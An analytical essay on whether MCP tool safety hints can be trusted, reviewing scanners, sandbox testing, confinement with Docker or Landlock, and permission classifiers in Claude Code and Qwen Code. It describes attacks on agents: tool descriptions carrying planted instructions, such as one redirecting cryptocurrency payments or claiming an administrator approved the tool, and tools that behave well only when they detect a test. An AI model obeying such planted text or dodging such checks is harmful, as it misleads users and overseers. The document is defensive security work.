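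An accurate description can also omit important information. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of how MCP servers expose files, points out that a tool can be described as handling local files without any mention of which directories it may open. Comparing the description with the code won't show whether the tool should be allowed to read a folder of passwords.

The study by Yao and colleagues comes closest to a static check of the hints themselves. It used models to classify tools as destructive or not from their code. To test the models on cases with known answers as well, the researchers edited the confirmation code or hints of 20 tools, left four unchanged and wrote 30 small servers. Both models correctly identified how each of these tools handled confirmation, including whether it carried a destructive hint. The models' disagreements with human reviewers showed that deciding whether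 a tool is destructive was harder.

### How many inconsistent tools does DCIChecker miss?

Shi and colleagues report a recall of 97.46%, meaning that DCIChecker flagged 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the hand-labelled sample. But flagged tools made up half of that sample, whereas in the full set unflagged tools outnumber them by almost eight to one. All five misses came from the unflagged half, so each miss represents many more tools in the full set than a correct detection does.

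| | Inconsistent in the sample | Tools in the full set | Estimated inconsistent tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 192 of 200 (96%) | 1,907 | 1,831 |
| Unflagged | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 15,123 | 378 |
| Total | 197 of 400 | 17,030 | 2,209 |

Recall over the full set is therefore about 83% (1,831 / 2,209). This estimate is imprecise because it extrapolates from only five misses. The 95% interval for the 2.5% runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%, which corresponds to recall of 68% to 94%. The correction also raises the estimated share of inconsistent tools from 11.2% to about 13%.

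The same sampling biases comparisons with other programs in DCIChecker's favour. Its closest rival, MCPDiff, found only 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools, but 192 of the 197 were in the sample because DCIChecker had flagged them. For a fairer test, the researchers altered consistent tools to make 280 inconsistent ones. DCIChecker found 263 of these and MCPDiff found 112, so DCIChecker seems better, at least at finding the kinds of inconsistency its designers had in mind. It found 39 of the 40 tools with a hidden change to stored data, the kind of inconsistency most relevant to `readOnlyHint`.

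A recall of 83% would be respectable for a check on careless authors, but it doesn't predict how many hostile tools DCIChecker would catch. DCIChecker follows calls only within a project, so a hostile author could put the harmful code in an outside library. The author could also write code comments meant to influence the model reading them. Yao and colleagues took the sensible precaution of telling their models to treat the code as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it, but such comments could still influence the models.

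### How reliable are security scanners?

*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) found that the existing MCP security scanners a registry might prefer to use are unreliable. The researchers collected 64,611 distinct servers and got more than 37,288 of them running. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results.

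A warning that applies to nearly all servers wouldn't help a host decide which ones to believe, even if every alert were correct. The result is consistent with the 0.56 precision that Kraishan measured for a different scanner, although that figure somewhat understates the scanner's precision because Kraishan counted undecidable cases as false alarms.

Scanners of agent skills have similar trouble. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skills for the OpenClaw agent, and they disagreed about 23,702 (38%). The most sensitive scanner found 61% of the problems in a reference set. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), which also compared three scanners, 81.9% of the skills with any alert were flagged by just one scanner, and 1.3% by all three. Some disagreement is expected because the scanners look for different things. An antivirus service may find malware in a skill's files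 but miss a dangerous instruction. A clean result from one scanner therefore means only that the skill passed that scanner's test.

A scanner that reads only the server's tool list performs worst. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested one on sessions with and without a tampered MCP server. It flagged 15.9% of the tampered sessions and 16.3% of the others, so its alerts were no help in identifying tampering. It missed reworded malicious instructions, and because it doesn't see the server's code, it could not detect changes made only there. It would miss a false hint on an otherwise ordinary tool for the same reason.

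### Running the tool on test data

Suppose a tester wants to check `list_files`, which its author has marked read-only. The tester starts the server in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with a folder of invented files, records a hash of each file, calls the tool, and computes the hashes again. If a file has changed or disappeared, and this doesn't happen when the tool isn't called, the read-only hint is false. The tester then restores the folder so that the next call starts from the same state.

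Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, apply this comparison to coding agents, which must declare what kind of action each shell command performs. If a command declared read-only changes a file, the declaration is false. They point out that the text of a command can't prove whether it changes files. A command to delete a missing file changes nothing, and a Python script can write files without containing any word that indicates it does.

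A tool can leave every local file untouched and still delete a customer record through a web request, so the tester also logs network traffic and system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system). The sandbox in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) records the web requests that MCP servers send to outside services, with their parameters. The tester still has to interpret the logs, because a connection to an unfamiliar address may be routine use of a service or data theft.

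In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) measured what each kind of evidence adds. They applied a fixed set of rejection rules to eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants with unchanged descriptions.

| Evidence available to the rules | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 5 | 5 |
| Plus system calls | 5 | 0 |
| Plus effects seen in test runs | 6 | 0 |
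| Plus source code | 7 | 2 |

With descriptions alone, the rules did no better than chance, because the malicious tools had the same descriptions as the harmless ones. Watching the tools run removed all the false rejections. Reading the source code exposed one more malicious tool, but it also counted against two harmless tools with powerful functions. Even with the best evidence, the rules never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions. Sixteen tools are too few to estimate error rates.

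Checking a tool's behaviour by running it also works regardless of the language the tool is written in. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a static and a dynamic analyser on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static analyser flagged both servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, while the dynamic analyser flagged all nine. Because every server was vulnerable, the test doesn't show how often either analyser would flag a server that isn't.

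The practical difficulty is getting servers to run. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to start servers from 91 popular code repositories and completed a basic scan of 35. Most of the others failed to build or start. Chen and colleagues did much better by having AI agents diagnose and repair failures, so a large comparison of hints with behaviour now looks feasible.

Testers also tend to avoid the tools that most need testing. In their deeper tests, Tan and colleagues skip any tool whose name or description suggests that it deletes, writes or updates something, to avoid doing damage. Their program would run a deletion tool falsely named `list_files`, but would skip one named `archive_and_delete` even if its author had marked it read-only. A tester with disposable data and a fully isolated server has less reason to skip such tools.

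### What a test can show about each hint

Tests can disprove only the hint values that would lead a host to take fewer precautions. A single modification disproves `readOnlyHint: true`. But `destructiveHint: true` means only that the tool may do something destructive, so harmless calls can't disprove it, however many are made. This helps the host, because a hostile author benefits from declaring the values that tests can disprove.

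| Value under test | What the tester does | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | Compares files, databases and accounts before and after a call | A change that the call caused |
| `destructiveHint: false` | Fills the system with existing data before the call | Old data that the call deleted or overwrote |
| `idempotentHint: true` | Makes the same call twice and compares the state after each | A further change from the second call |
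| `openWorldHint: false` | Logs network traffic during the call | Contact with something outside the declared domain |

The tester has to decide what counts as a change. Many tools write log files or save copies of recent results, and a strict comparison would treat all of them as modifying their environment. Stacklok's proposal, described earlier, would count only a read-only tool's writes to anything outside itself. That is more practical, though a log that records a user's private searches may matter to the user.

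Some effects occur after the tool has replied. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a browser click that starts a timer in a web application. The click returns normally, but the application may save something later. A tester who checks for changes immediately after the reply would miss it.

Li also shows why passing the test for `idempotentHint` doesn't make every retry safe. Suppose a host sends a call that sets a value to 10, gets no reply, and retries successfully. It then sets the value to 20. If the first call was only delayed, it may now arrive and set the value back to 10. The hint is true, because setting a value to 10 twice in a row changes nothing the second time, but the user has still lost the later update. In 15 tests on a real database, a rule that relied only on this kind of repeatability left the wrong value five times. Li chose the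 cases to provoke such conflicts, so this is not a typical failure rate.

File writes have a subtler version of the problem, because the file server that Li tested empties a file before writing the new contents. A delayed first attempt can therefore empty the file after the retry has succeeded, then fill it again. A program that read the file in between would find it empty, but a tester who checked only the final contents would see nothing wrong. A host that retries automatically needs information about what happens to late calls, which the hint doesn't cover. Conversely, Trofimov and Novikov note that a tool may recognise and ignore duplicate calls without declaring it, so a missing hint doesn't mean that retries are unsafe.

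Tan and colleagues compared the network activity of 33 servers with what those servers appeared to declare. This is the best available evidence on `openWorldHint`, although they judged the declarations from tool names, descriptions and schemas, not from the hint itself.

| | Network activity seen | None seen |
|---|---|---|
| Declared tools that may contact outside services | 5 | 14 |
| Declared no such tools | 4 | 10 |

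The 14 servers in the top right behaved consistently with their metadata, since a tool that may use the network doesn't have to use it in every test. One of the four servers in the bottom left offered a tool for desktop settings and tried to connect to an outside host, though nothing in its metadata suggested network use. If its author had also set `openWorldHint` to false, the log would have been a good reason for the tester to reject the hint. The ten servers in the last cell remain uncertain because they might have used the network if their tools had been called with other arguments.

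### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a tool breaks its hint in a fraction p of calls, independently each time. The chance that n test calls all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A tester who sees n clean runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that p is below about

3 / n.

After 30 clean runs, the tool may still break its hint in up to about 10% of calls. After 300, the limit is 1%.

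The more harm a tool could do, the more clean runs the host needs before it can skip the dialog. As calculated earlier, a host should skip the dialog only if p × H is less than c, where H is the harm and c is the cost of a dialog. If a dialog costs $0.10 and the possible harm is $4, p must be below 2.5%, which takes about 120 clean runs to establish. If the possible harm is $2,000, p must be below one in 20,000, which takes about 60,000 clean runs. At three seconds per run, including the reset, testing that one tool would take about two days.

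The calculation assumes that the test calls resemble the calls the model will make in real use. If the tester of an `execute_sql` tool sends only `SELECT` queries, 300 clean runs don't show how the tool handles `DROP`. *ProbeID* describes a tool that requires a login token and an impostor that accepts any token. The two behaved identically whenever the token was valid, so only a tester who also tried invalid tokens could tell them apart.

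Reading the code can reveal branches that the tests haven't reached, and the tester can then choose arguments that reach them. For example, if the code handles file names that begin with a dot differently, a few calls with such names are more useful than hundreds with ordinary ones.

### Tools that behave well when tested

The 3/n bound does not hold if the tool can recognise a test. A tool that deletes files only in real use will pass every test, so running more tests adds no evidence.

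Suppose that out of 1,000 tools marked read-only, 980 are harmless, ten have careless authors and modify something in 10% of calls, and ten have hostile authors and behave well whenever they detect a test. A careless tool has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of passing 30 test calls, so on average 0.4 of the ten go undetected. All ten hostile tools pass. Testing has halved the share of bad tools, from 2% to about 1%, but nearly all the bad tools that remain are the hostile ones, which would do the most harm.

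A tool can detect a test in many ways, such as by looking for an account with no history or a sandbox without internet access. Tan and colleagues trace test data by planting marker strings with a fixed prefix in it, and a hostile tool could look for that prefix. A tool can also delay its harmful behaviour. The malicious server in the NSA's guidance turned harmful after its second use, so it would have passed a test of two calls. The impostors in *ProbeID* did not try to distinguish test calls from real ones, and the study leaves open how well its method would work against impostors that do.

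A tester can make tests harder for a tool to detect by using realistic data, varying the timing and repeating the tests at random after users have installed the tool. A host could also compare the state before and after real calls, where there is no test to detect, but it would discover a deletion only after it had happened. Bobadilla and colleagues suggest that a stricter system could stop the agent or restore the files at that point. Restoring the earlier state works for a local folder but not for an email or a payment, which the host would need technical limits to block beforehand.

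### Remote servers hide the code and most of the effects

With a remote server, the tester sees only the replies and can't read the code, take a snapshot of the machine or log its outgoing traffic. A tool that deletes a record can send the same reply as one that doesn't.

Outside tests still find some problems. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports tests of 414 internet-facing MCP servers that led to 68 registered vulnerabilities. It also warns that a deployed server may differ considerably from its registry entry, which is a reason to test the live service even when its source code is public. Many security weaknesses are visible in a server's replies, for example when it answers someone who hasn't logged in, but a false `readOnlyHint` shows up as changes to the stored data.

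A tester can check a tool's declared behaviour if they can inspect the data the tool acts on without using the tool. For example, they could create ten orders in a test account, call `search_orders`, and then check on the service's website whether all ten are still there. This would catch a tool that cancels orders but not one that copies them, though copying doesn't contradict any of the four hints.

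Researchers who test other people's servers have to be careful not to cause damage. For *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026), they called tools that didn't exist and sent invalid arguments to tools that appeared to be read-only. They didn't try to create or change anything, and they acknowledge that this left out half-finished changes and calls that might be unsafe to repeat, which are the cases that matter for `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint`. A directory can test more freely with a test account, though the server may recognise the account.

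### What a host should do with the result

One confirmed contradiction is enough to refute a hint that would let the host take less care, because the hint is supposed to hold for every call. The host should then ignore the hint and return to the pessimistic default for that tool, however many earlier runs matched the hint.

The host also has reason to doubt the server's other hints. Of the 1,907 tools that DCIChecker flagged, 1,480 (78%) were on a server with at least one other flagged tool, and 183 servers accounted for 60% of all cases. Large servers have more tools that could be flagged, and these figures concern descriptions, not hints. But developers probably repeat their mistakes in hints too, especially if they copy them from a template. A registry with limited time could therefore test a few tools on every server and examine the rest wherever one fails.

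If a test finds no conflict between a tool's behaviour and its hint, the result supports the hint only for the version, arguments and data tested. A host could reasonably skip confirmation dialogs for similar calls to the same version when little is at stake. If the tool's author may be hostile and the loss could be large, the host should keep asking for confirmation, because a tool designed to pass the test would have produced the same result.

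## Can a host confine a server so that its declaration has to hold?

A host that can take away a server's write access doesn't need to know whether `readOnlyHint: true` is honest. It can treat the hint as a request to run without that access. A tool that only reads then works as before, while a mislabelled one gets an error when it tries to change something. The hint becomes what the Model Context Protocol maintainers call a contract, because the host now enforces it instead of relying on the author's word.

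Confinement also reduces what an attacker can gain from a false declaration. If an attacker marks a deletion tool as read-only, the host prevents that tool from deleting anything. Behaving well during a test doesn't help the attacker either, because the host applies the limits to every call.

### A file-search server that can't write

Suppose a user installs a local server with one tool, `search_files`, which its author has marked `readOnlyHint: true` and `openWorldHint: false`. The hints arrive in the server's tool list, so the host has to start the server before it can read them. It therefore starts the server under the tightest limits that still let it work. With Docker, the command might be:

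```
docker run -i --rm --read-only --network none \
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/ana/project,dst=/project,readonly \
  file-search
```

The `--read-only` option prevents changes to the container's own files, and `--network none` removes network access. The `--mount` option can give the server read-only access to one of the user's folders, while the rest of the disk stays inaccessible. The host can still communicate with the server because they exchange messages through the server's standard input and output, which need no network.

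The server returns its tool list. Both hints match limits that are already in place, so the host keeps those limits. If the author had set `readOnlyHint` to false, the host would have had to decide whether to restart the server with a writable folder.

The user now asks for every file that mentions a lease. The server reads the folder and returns three paths, and the host shows no dialog. If the server's code also tries to delete the files it finds, the operating system blocks the deletion and returns an error such as "Read-only file system", so the files remain even though the hint was false and nobody detected it.

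In *My Credentials, Please*, testers gave a server called mcp-architect an argument that made it write a marker file outside its storage folder. When they repeated the call in a sandbox, the operating system blocked the write.

Careless authors will run into these limits too. A search tool that saves an index next to the user's files would fail on its first run. The failure is a nuisance, but it gives authors feedback that they wouldn't get from hints alone. The host can prevent some needless failures by giving the server a temporary folder and emptying it afterwards.

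A harder problem is that hints describe single tools, while these limits apply to the whole server process. Suppose the server also offers `save_report`, truthfully marked as writing. If the host makes the folder writable for `save_report`, `search_files` can write there too, so the host again has to trust its read-only label. The host could run two copies of the server, one without write access for the tools marked read-only and one with write access for the rest. This works only if the tools don't need to share information in memory.

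### Which control fits each hint

Permissions can enforce two of the four hints fairly well on a local server.

| Hint value, read as a request | Control on a local server | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | Read-only folders, and no credential that can write to an outside account | Well for files; for accounts, it depends on the credential |
| `openWorldHint: false` | No network, or a short list of permitted addresses | Well with no network, less well with a list |
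| `destructiveHint: false` | Snapshots or append-only storage | The host can undo damage to files but not to outside accounts |
| `idempotentHint: true` | A record of finished calls that answers repeats | Poorly from outside the server |

Read-only folders don't protect anything outside the user's computer. A tool that can't change local files could still delete customer records from a remote database if it has a network connection and the database password. Cutting off the network prevents this, but it also disables a web search tool, which can truthfully be declared both read-only and open-world.

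*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox that can restrict web requests by method, host and path. A host could use it to allow only requests that by convention fetch a page without changing anything, but websites don't have to follow that convention. The sandbox can check these details on encrypted connections only if the confined program accepts the sandbox's own certificate.

A host can't easily enforce `destructiveHint: false` with ordinary file permissions, because a program that is allowed to write in a folder can usually also overwrite or delete what is already there. Sandlock instead captures a program's changes in a separate layer, which the host can then merge into the real files, discard or keep for inspection.

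A host could merge the changes automatically if they only add new files, and ask the user if an existing file has changed or disappeared. The dialog would list what the tool had done, which is better evidence than any label. But Sandlock merges or discards the changes when the program exits, and an MCP server usually runs for a whole session, so deciding after every call would require restarting the server each time.

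Append-only storage allows new records but not changes to old ones. It suits logs and notes better than documents that people edit.

`idempotentHint: true` is a claim about repeated calls, and file and network permissions can't block only the repeat. A layer between the host and the tool could store the results of finished calls and return the stored result when a call is repeated. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes such a layer for short programs that call several tools. If a program has to run again, the layer replays the results of writes that had already finished. It can record which writes finished because it runs on the service's side and handles every call. A host that loses its connection before receiving an answer can't determine whether the write finished.

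### Containers, operating-system rules and WebAssembly

A container gives a program its own view of the files and network while sharing the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) would require every MCP server to run in a container or virtual machine. Each server would have a file system that is read-only by default, a list of permitted network addresses, and limits on memory, disk and processor use.

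An operating-system sandbox runs the program in its usual place, while the kernel restricts what it can open or connect to. On Linux, Landlock restricts file paths and network ports, and seccomp blocks whole types of request to the kernel. Neither needs administrator rights. AppArmor and SELinux do a similar job and are more mature, but *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025) finds them far more complex to set up. macOS has its own sandbox.

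Wang and Zheng report start-up times of about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock and 300 for Docker. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and won't run on an older kernel, so it never silently applies weaker rules.

WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs, which can't access files or the network unless the software running them grants that access. The scanner built by Tan and colleagues grants access to selected environment variables (settings that often include access keys) and one data folder, and by default it denies or supervises network use. This works only for servers available in a compatible form. Tan and colleagues run other servers natively and advise adding Docker or Bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox, if the server is untrusted. Containers and operating-system sandboxes can run servers unmodified, so for now they work for more servers.

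### Permissions derived from a server's code

The most developed system for confining MCP servers replaces hints with a list of permissions. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each server come with a manifest, a file that names the kinds of access it needs. The permissions are modelled on Android's app permissions and include reading files, writing files, using the network and recording audio.

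The host can read the manifest before starting the server. The user then turns each general permission into a specific one, such as read access to one folder or a connection to one web address. A container enforces these specific permissions without any change to the server. If someone tries to add a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, the system stops the run.

The server's developer may still write the manifest, so it is as self-declared as a hint. But unlike a false hint, a manifest that requests too little access makes the server fail, and one that requests too much shows the user the excess. The container can't determine whether a weather tool has a good reason to read the user's documents, and will allow it to if the user agrees.

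Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers from their code and documentation. They generated two versions for each server, one of them using Android's own vocabulary for comparison, at a total cost of $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers and report an accuracy of 80.9%. Most developers never replied, so that figure is based on only 21 verdicts, 17 of them favourable.

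Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96%. Many of those decisions are easy, such as whether a database server needs the camera, so the exact match on 28 of the 48 manifests is more informative. Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were permissions that the generator had left out, which makes a server malfunction but gives it no extra access.

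The manifests also show how many servers could run under limits as tight as those in the file-search example. By the generator's count, 49.3% of the 296 servers need to write files and 83.1% need outgoing network access, so at most about one in six could run with no network. For the rest, the host has to choose which addresses to permit, and much of the protection depends on that choice.

Bühler and colleagues tested the container on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It blocked the attacks from eight servers and some of those from a ninth. The attacks from the other five stayed within the permissions or didn't touch the computer's resources. One of these five servers told the time and did nothing its permissions forbade, but its tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server.

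The slowdown is small. The container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's start-up, and less than a millisecond on average to operations such as reading a file. Without a container, the same servers took roughly 80 to 680 milliseconds to start. A host that restarted a server for every call, as Sandlock's file snapshots would require, would therefore wait far longer for the server than for the sandbox.

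AgentBound's permissions apply to a whole server. The system in *My Credentials, Please* works out limits for each tool. A language model drafts a list of folders the tool may read or write, based on its description, its input schema and the way the server is launched. The system then adds any folders that the code plainly needs. To test the limits, it places a fake credential outside them and makes three checks:

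- without the sandbox, a malicious call can read the credential;
- inside the sandbox, an ordinary call still works;
- inside the sandbox, the malicious call no longer gets the credential.

All 150 confirmed vulnerabilities passed, but this isn't a success rate, because a vulnerability had to pass to count as confirmed. It does show that in at least 150 cases, limits can stop an attack without breaking normal use. The researchers didn't measure how often the inferred folders were correct.

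They also suggest adding an `fs_scope` field to MCP's tool list, where an author would declare the folders a tool needs to read and write. The host would show this declaration to the user before approval and then enforce it. A sandbox needs those folder locations, and `readOnlyHint` indicates only whether a tool writes.

### VS Code drops the dialog for sandboxed servers

The Model Context Protocol's official security guidance recommends confinement but doesn't require it. Under this guidance, hosts "SHOULD" run local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges, restrict their access to files and the network, and let users grant more access when a server needs it. The "MUST" rules in that part of the guidance concern one-click installation, where the host has to show the exact command and get the user's approval. A host can therefore follow every "MUST" there and still run the server with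 all of the user's privileges.

Some hosts sandbox the model's shell commands but not the MCP servers. Claude Code's built-in sandbox works this way. The Claude Code documentation tells users who turn off permission prompts to run the whole session in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program, so that the limits cover the servers too.

VS Code can confine a local server. According to VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, the user sets `sandboxEnabled` to true, then lists the folders the server may write to, the folders it may not read and the web domains it may contact. The sandbox works only on macOS and Linux, so it would not have helped on the Windows machine where Apiiro saw a fake trading server launch malware before the first tool call.

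Once a server is in the sandbox, VS Code approves its tool calls automatically, "because the server runs in a controlled environment". Yao and colleagues found the same exemption in the source code. This makes sense for the file-search server, because a dialog could prevent almost nothing more.

But the documentation doesn't require the sandbox's limits to be tight. The sample configuration in the VS Code reference gives a server write access to the user's whole workspace. A deletion tool in that sandbox could empty the workspace without a confirmation dialog, even if its author had truthfully marked it destructive. An email server with accurate metadata and permission to contact its mail service could likewise send a message the user never wanted. Turning on the sandbox removes the confirmation that VS Code would otherwise have requested before both calls.

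This fits poorly with VS Code's own general advice in *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. It explains that approval determines whether an action may run without asking, while a sandbox determines which resources the process can reach. It describes sandboxing as a complement to approval checks, not a replacement for them.

Read access is also a weak point. The settings block only the folders the user lists, so the user has to think of every folder worth hiding. A server could read a secret in an unlisted folder and send it out through any permitted domain.

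A more careful host would check what the sandbox still allows. In the rule for skipping dialogs (p × H less than c), confinement lowers H, the size of the possible harm, regardless of who wrote the server. If a server has no writable folder, no network access and no valuable credential, H may be small enough for the host to skip the dialog. But if the server can write to the user's only copy of a project, H is about as large as before, and the host should keep the dialog for tools that might destroy something.

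Even a server with no network access can pass private data or planted instructions to the model, and its sandbox doesn't restrict the other tools in the session.

### Remote servers: narrow credentials and less data

None of these limits apply to a server on someone else's computer, and 49.7% of listed servers were available only that way in August 2026. The host can't make the operator's disk read-only or block the operator's network, but it does control which credentials and data it sends.

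Suppose a stranger's server summarises the user's calendar, which a separate company stores. If the user gives the server read-only permission, the calendar company will refuse any attempt to delete an event. Even if the server falsely declares `readOnlyHint: true`, the call fails and does no harm, as in the file-search example. The VS Code security guide advises using credentials with only the permissions a task requires, and warns that access to an allowed service can include making changes there.

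This protection depends on someone other than the server's operator checking the credential. If the operator also stores the calendar, a read-only credential limits the operator only as far as the operator's own software enforces it. The credential would still help if someone stole it, or if a model called the wrong tool on an honest server.

The Model Context Protocol's authorisation guidance recommends that a host start with permission for low-risk reading and ask for more when an operation needs it. But if the server doesn't initially name any permissions, the host falls back on requesting every permission the server lists, because a general-purpose host can't determine which ones matter. The server therefore influences how much access it receives. If the user has enabled only tools marked read-only, the host could use those hints to request only read permissions, provided it can identify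 them.

With a read-only credential, the calendar server can still read every appointment and copy it elsewhere. No host can enforce `openWorldHint: false` for a remote server, because the data is already on the operator's machine by the time the server receives a call. The hint then amounts to a promise about what the operator will do next. A firewall on the user's side can't detect whether the operator passes the data on, since the only traffic it handles is the permitted connection to the server. Remote attestation could at best show which program received the data.

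The host can still limit what it sends to a server. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* proposes a gateway that inspects traffic in both directions and blocks secrets before they reach a server. Such a filter can recognise an access key by its format, but it can't easily tell that an ordinary paragraph describes a confidential merger. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), which tests security rules for agents that call tools, runs into the same limit, because permissions granted call by call can't be used to inspect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an authorised destination.

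Restricting a local server to a list of permitted addresses doesn't stop it from leaking data through those addresses. In tests reported in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, such a list stopped all 71 malicious variants that sent data to an attacker's host, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one. It probably wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp either, because the hidden copies were emails sent through the mail service that the tool has to contact.

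The user of a remote server has to assume that the operator can keep whatever a call contains. If the user wants one clause of a contract summarised, the host can send only that clause. If even the clause is too sensitive for the operator to see, the work has to stay on a local server with no network access.

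## Should someone other than the server assign the risk label?

A host can also ignore the server's hints and use a risk label written by someone else. A hostile server author then can't remove a dialog by setting one value to true. But if the labeller's only evidence is what the author wrote about the tool, the author still influences the label.

| Labeller | Evidence it usually has | Who pays | How it keeps up with changes | How it tends to fail |
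|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host's maker | The code of its own built-in tools | The maker | New labels ship with new code | It has no labels for most outside tools |
| The organisation deploying the agent | Its own accounts, contracts and data, and sometimes the server's code | The organisation, which also bears the losses | Staff revise the rules | An old exemption stays in force after the tool changes |
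| An independent rater | Descriptions, and sometimes code or test results | Server authors, or the customers who use the ratings | Repeat scans | Ratings are lenient or out of date |
| A model that labels each tool or call | Names, descriptions, call arguments or the user's request | Whoever runs the host | It can decide again at every call | It misses some dangerous calls, and text can mislead it |

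### Rules from the host's maker and the operator

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user approves most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in auto mode a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fixed list of tools that skip this review. They are built-in tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search. Anthropic wrote them, and no outside author can add one to the list. OpenClaw's developers chose much the same approach when they fixed their flaw. The drawback is that the list doesn't cover outside tools, so calls to them go to the classifier unless the user has written a rule for them.

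Qwen Code, a coding agent derived from Google's Gemini CLI, also lets its users write such rules. In its Auto Mode, a `deny` rule blocks a tool, an `ask` rule forces a dialog and an `allow` rule lets it run, all without consulting the classifier. A company could allow `mcp__files__list_files` and require a dialog for `mcp__files__delete_file`, whatever hints the server sends.

These rules matter most when no user is present. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code runs without an interactive user and no other mode is set, it denies any call that needs approval unless the operator has approved it in advance, for example with an `allow` rule.

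The operator also has information that no server author or outside rater has, such as whether an account holds real customer data or test data. It suffers the loss if a label is wrong, so it has good reason to be careful, but it can still be careless. Anthropic found that many users had written blanket rules for convenience, such as one that allows every shell command. Claude Code and Qwen Code both suspend the broadest rules while auto mode is on.

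Such rules can go out of date, as remembered approvals can. Qwen Code's example `allow` rule names a server and a tool but no version, so it would still apply after the tool changed.

### When the labeller reads only the author's words

PolicyLayer, a company that sells controls for MCP servers, has a catalogue of more than 18,000 tools that it "independently classifies". It analyses their names, descriptions and input schemas, and presents this as verification beyond self-reported hints. But the server's author also wrote those fields, so the classification still depends on the author even though it doesn't depend on the hints.

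Suppose an address-book server offers a tool called `find_duplicates`, described as "Find duplicate contacts in a group" and marked read-only. Its code finds the duplicates and then deletes all but the newest copy of each contact.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | Label it supports |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | The author | Read-only |
| Name, description and input schema | The author | Read-only |
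| Call arguments, `{"group": "clients"}` | The model | Read-only |
| The code, which sends delete requests | The author, but it determines what happens | Destructive |
| A test account with six contacts before the call and four after | The tester | Destructive |

If an administrator, a rater and a model each label this tool from its description, the host has three labels that agree with the hint. They don't independently confirm it, because all three are based on one sentence by one author. Independent confirmation requires evidence that the author can't change without changing what the tool does.

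A labeller can sometimes judge a call's risk from its arguments alone. For a tool like `execute_sql`, the danger is visible in the query, regardless of the tool's description. For `find_duplicates`, the argument shows which contacts are at risk, but the deletion is in the server's code, so the labeller has to read that code or observe the tool's effects. Both methods have the limits described earlier.

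Labels based on descriptions still help with careless authors, many of whom leave out the hints. Authors have a reason to describe their tools accurately, because models select tools based on their descriptions. But even honest names and descriptions can omit the danger. In the 40 repositories whose tools Yao and colleagues listed in full, their automatic filter had found 188 tools that were destructive but flagged only 54 of them as possibly destructive. The filter relied on names, descriptions, hints and signs of a confirmation step, and it missed the other 134 (71%). A language model reading the same text would probably do better, but it can't recover a fact the text omits.

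A hostile author can also use the description to mislead the labelling model, for example by claiming that an administrator has already classified the tool as safe.

A gateway between the host and its servers can still rely on what the servers declare. Dumbris (2026), in *Deep Dive*, describes MCPProxy, a gateway that turns servers' hints into separate permission levels for read, write and destructive calls. An operator can enforce a policy on those levels, but a deletion tool falsely marked read-only gets the read level. PolicyLayer applies policies to its own labels before a call runs, so it doesn't rely on hints, though it still relies on tool descriptions.

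Under Stacklok's proposal to check hints against source code, clients would no longer have to rely on an untrusted server's description of its own tools. Tools from outside Stacklok's registry would keep the pessimistic defaults. It isn't clear whether the company has implemented the check, because one April 2026 article calls it a "natural next step" and later describes it as done.

### The `trustedHint` proposal

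SEP-1487, a proposal for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), is called `trustedHint`. The MCP maintainers' March 2026 overview gives only its name and its status, "Proposal".

Letting servers set this hint themselves would be circular, because hosts may rely on hints only from trusted servers. A host would have to trust the server before it could believe the server's claim to be trusted. The hint could carry information if a registry or administrator supplied it, but then the host should get it directly from them, because a hostile server could alter anything it passes along.

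The proposal seems to have stalled. It isn't among the four proposals on the April agenda of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) interest group on annotations, and it wasn't in the MCP index of accepted and final proposals in late November 2026. It may be dormant, the status MCP rules give a proposal with no sponsor after 180 days. A dormant proposal can return if it finds a sponsor.

### A model that judges each call

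Yao and colleagues found that a fresh installation of Qwen Code starts in Auto Mode. File edits inside the user's workspace and calls to built-in reading tools run immediately. Most other calls, including those to MCP tools, go to a language model that reviews them in two stages. The first stage only decides whether to block the call. If it would block, the second stage reasons about the call at more length and may allow it. If the model is unavailable, Qwen Code blocks the call, and after three policy blocks in a row it asks the user about the next one.

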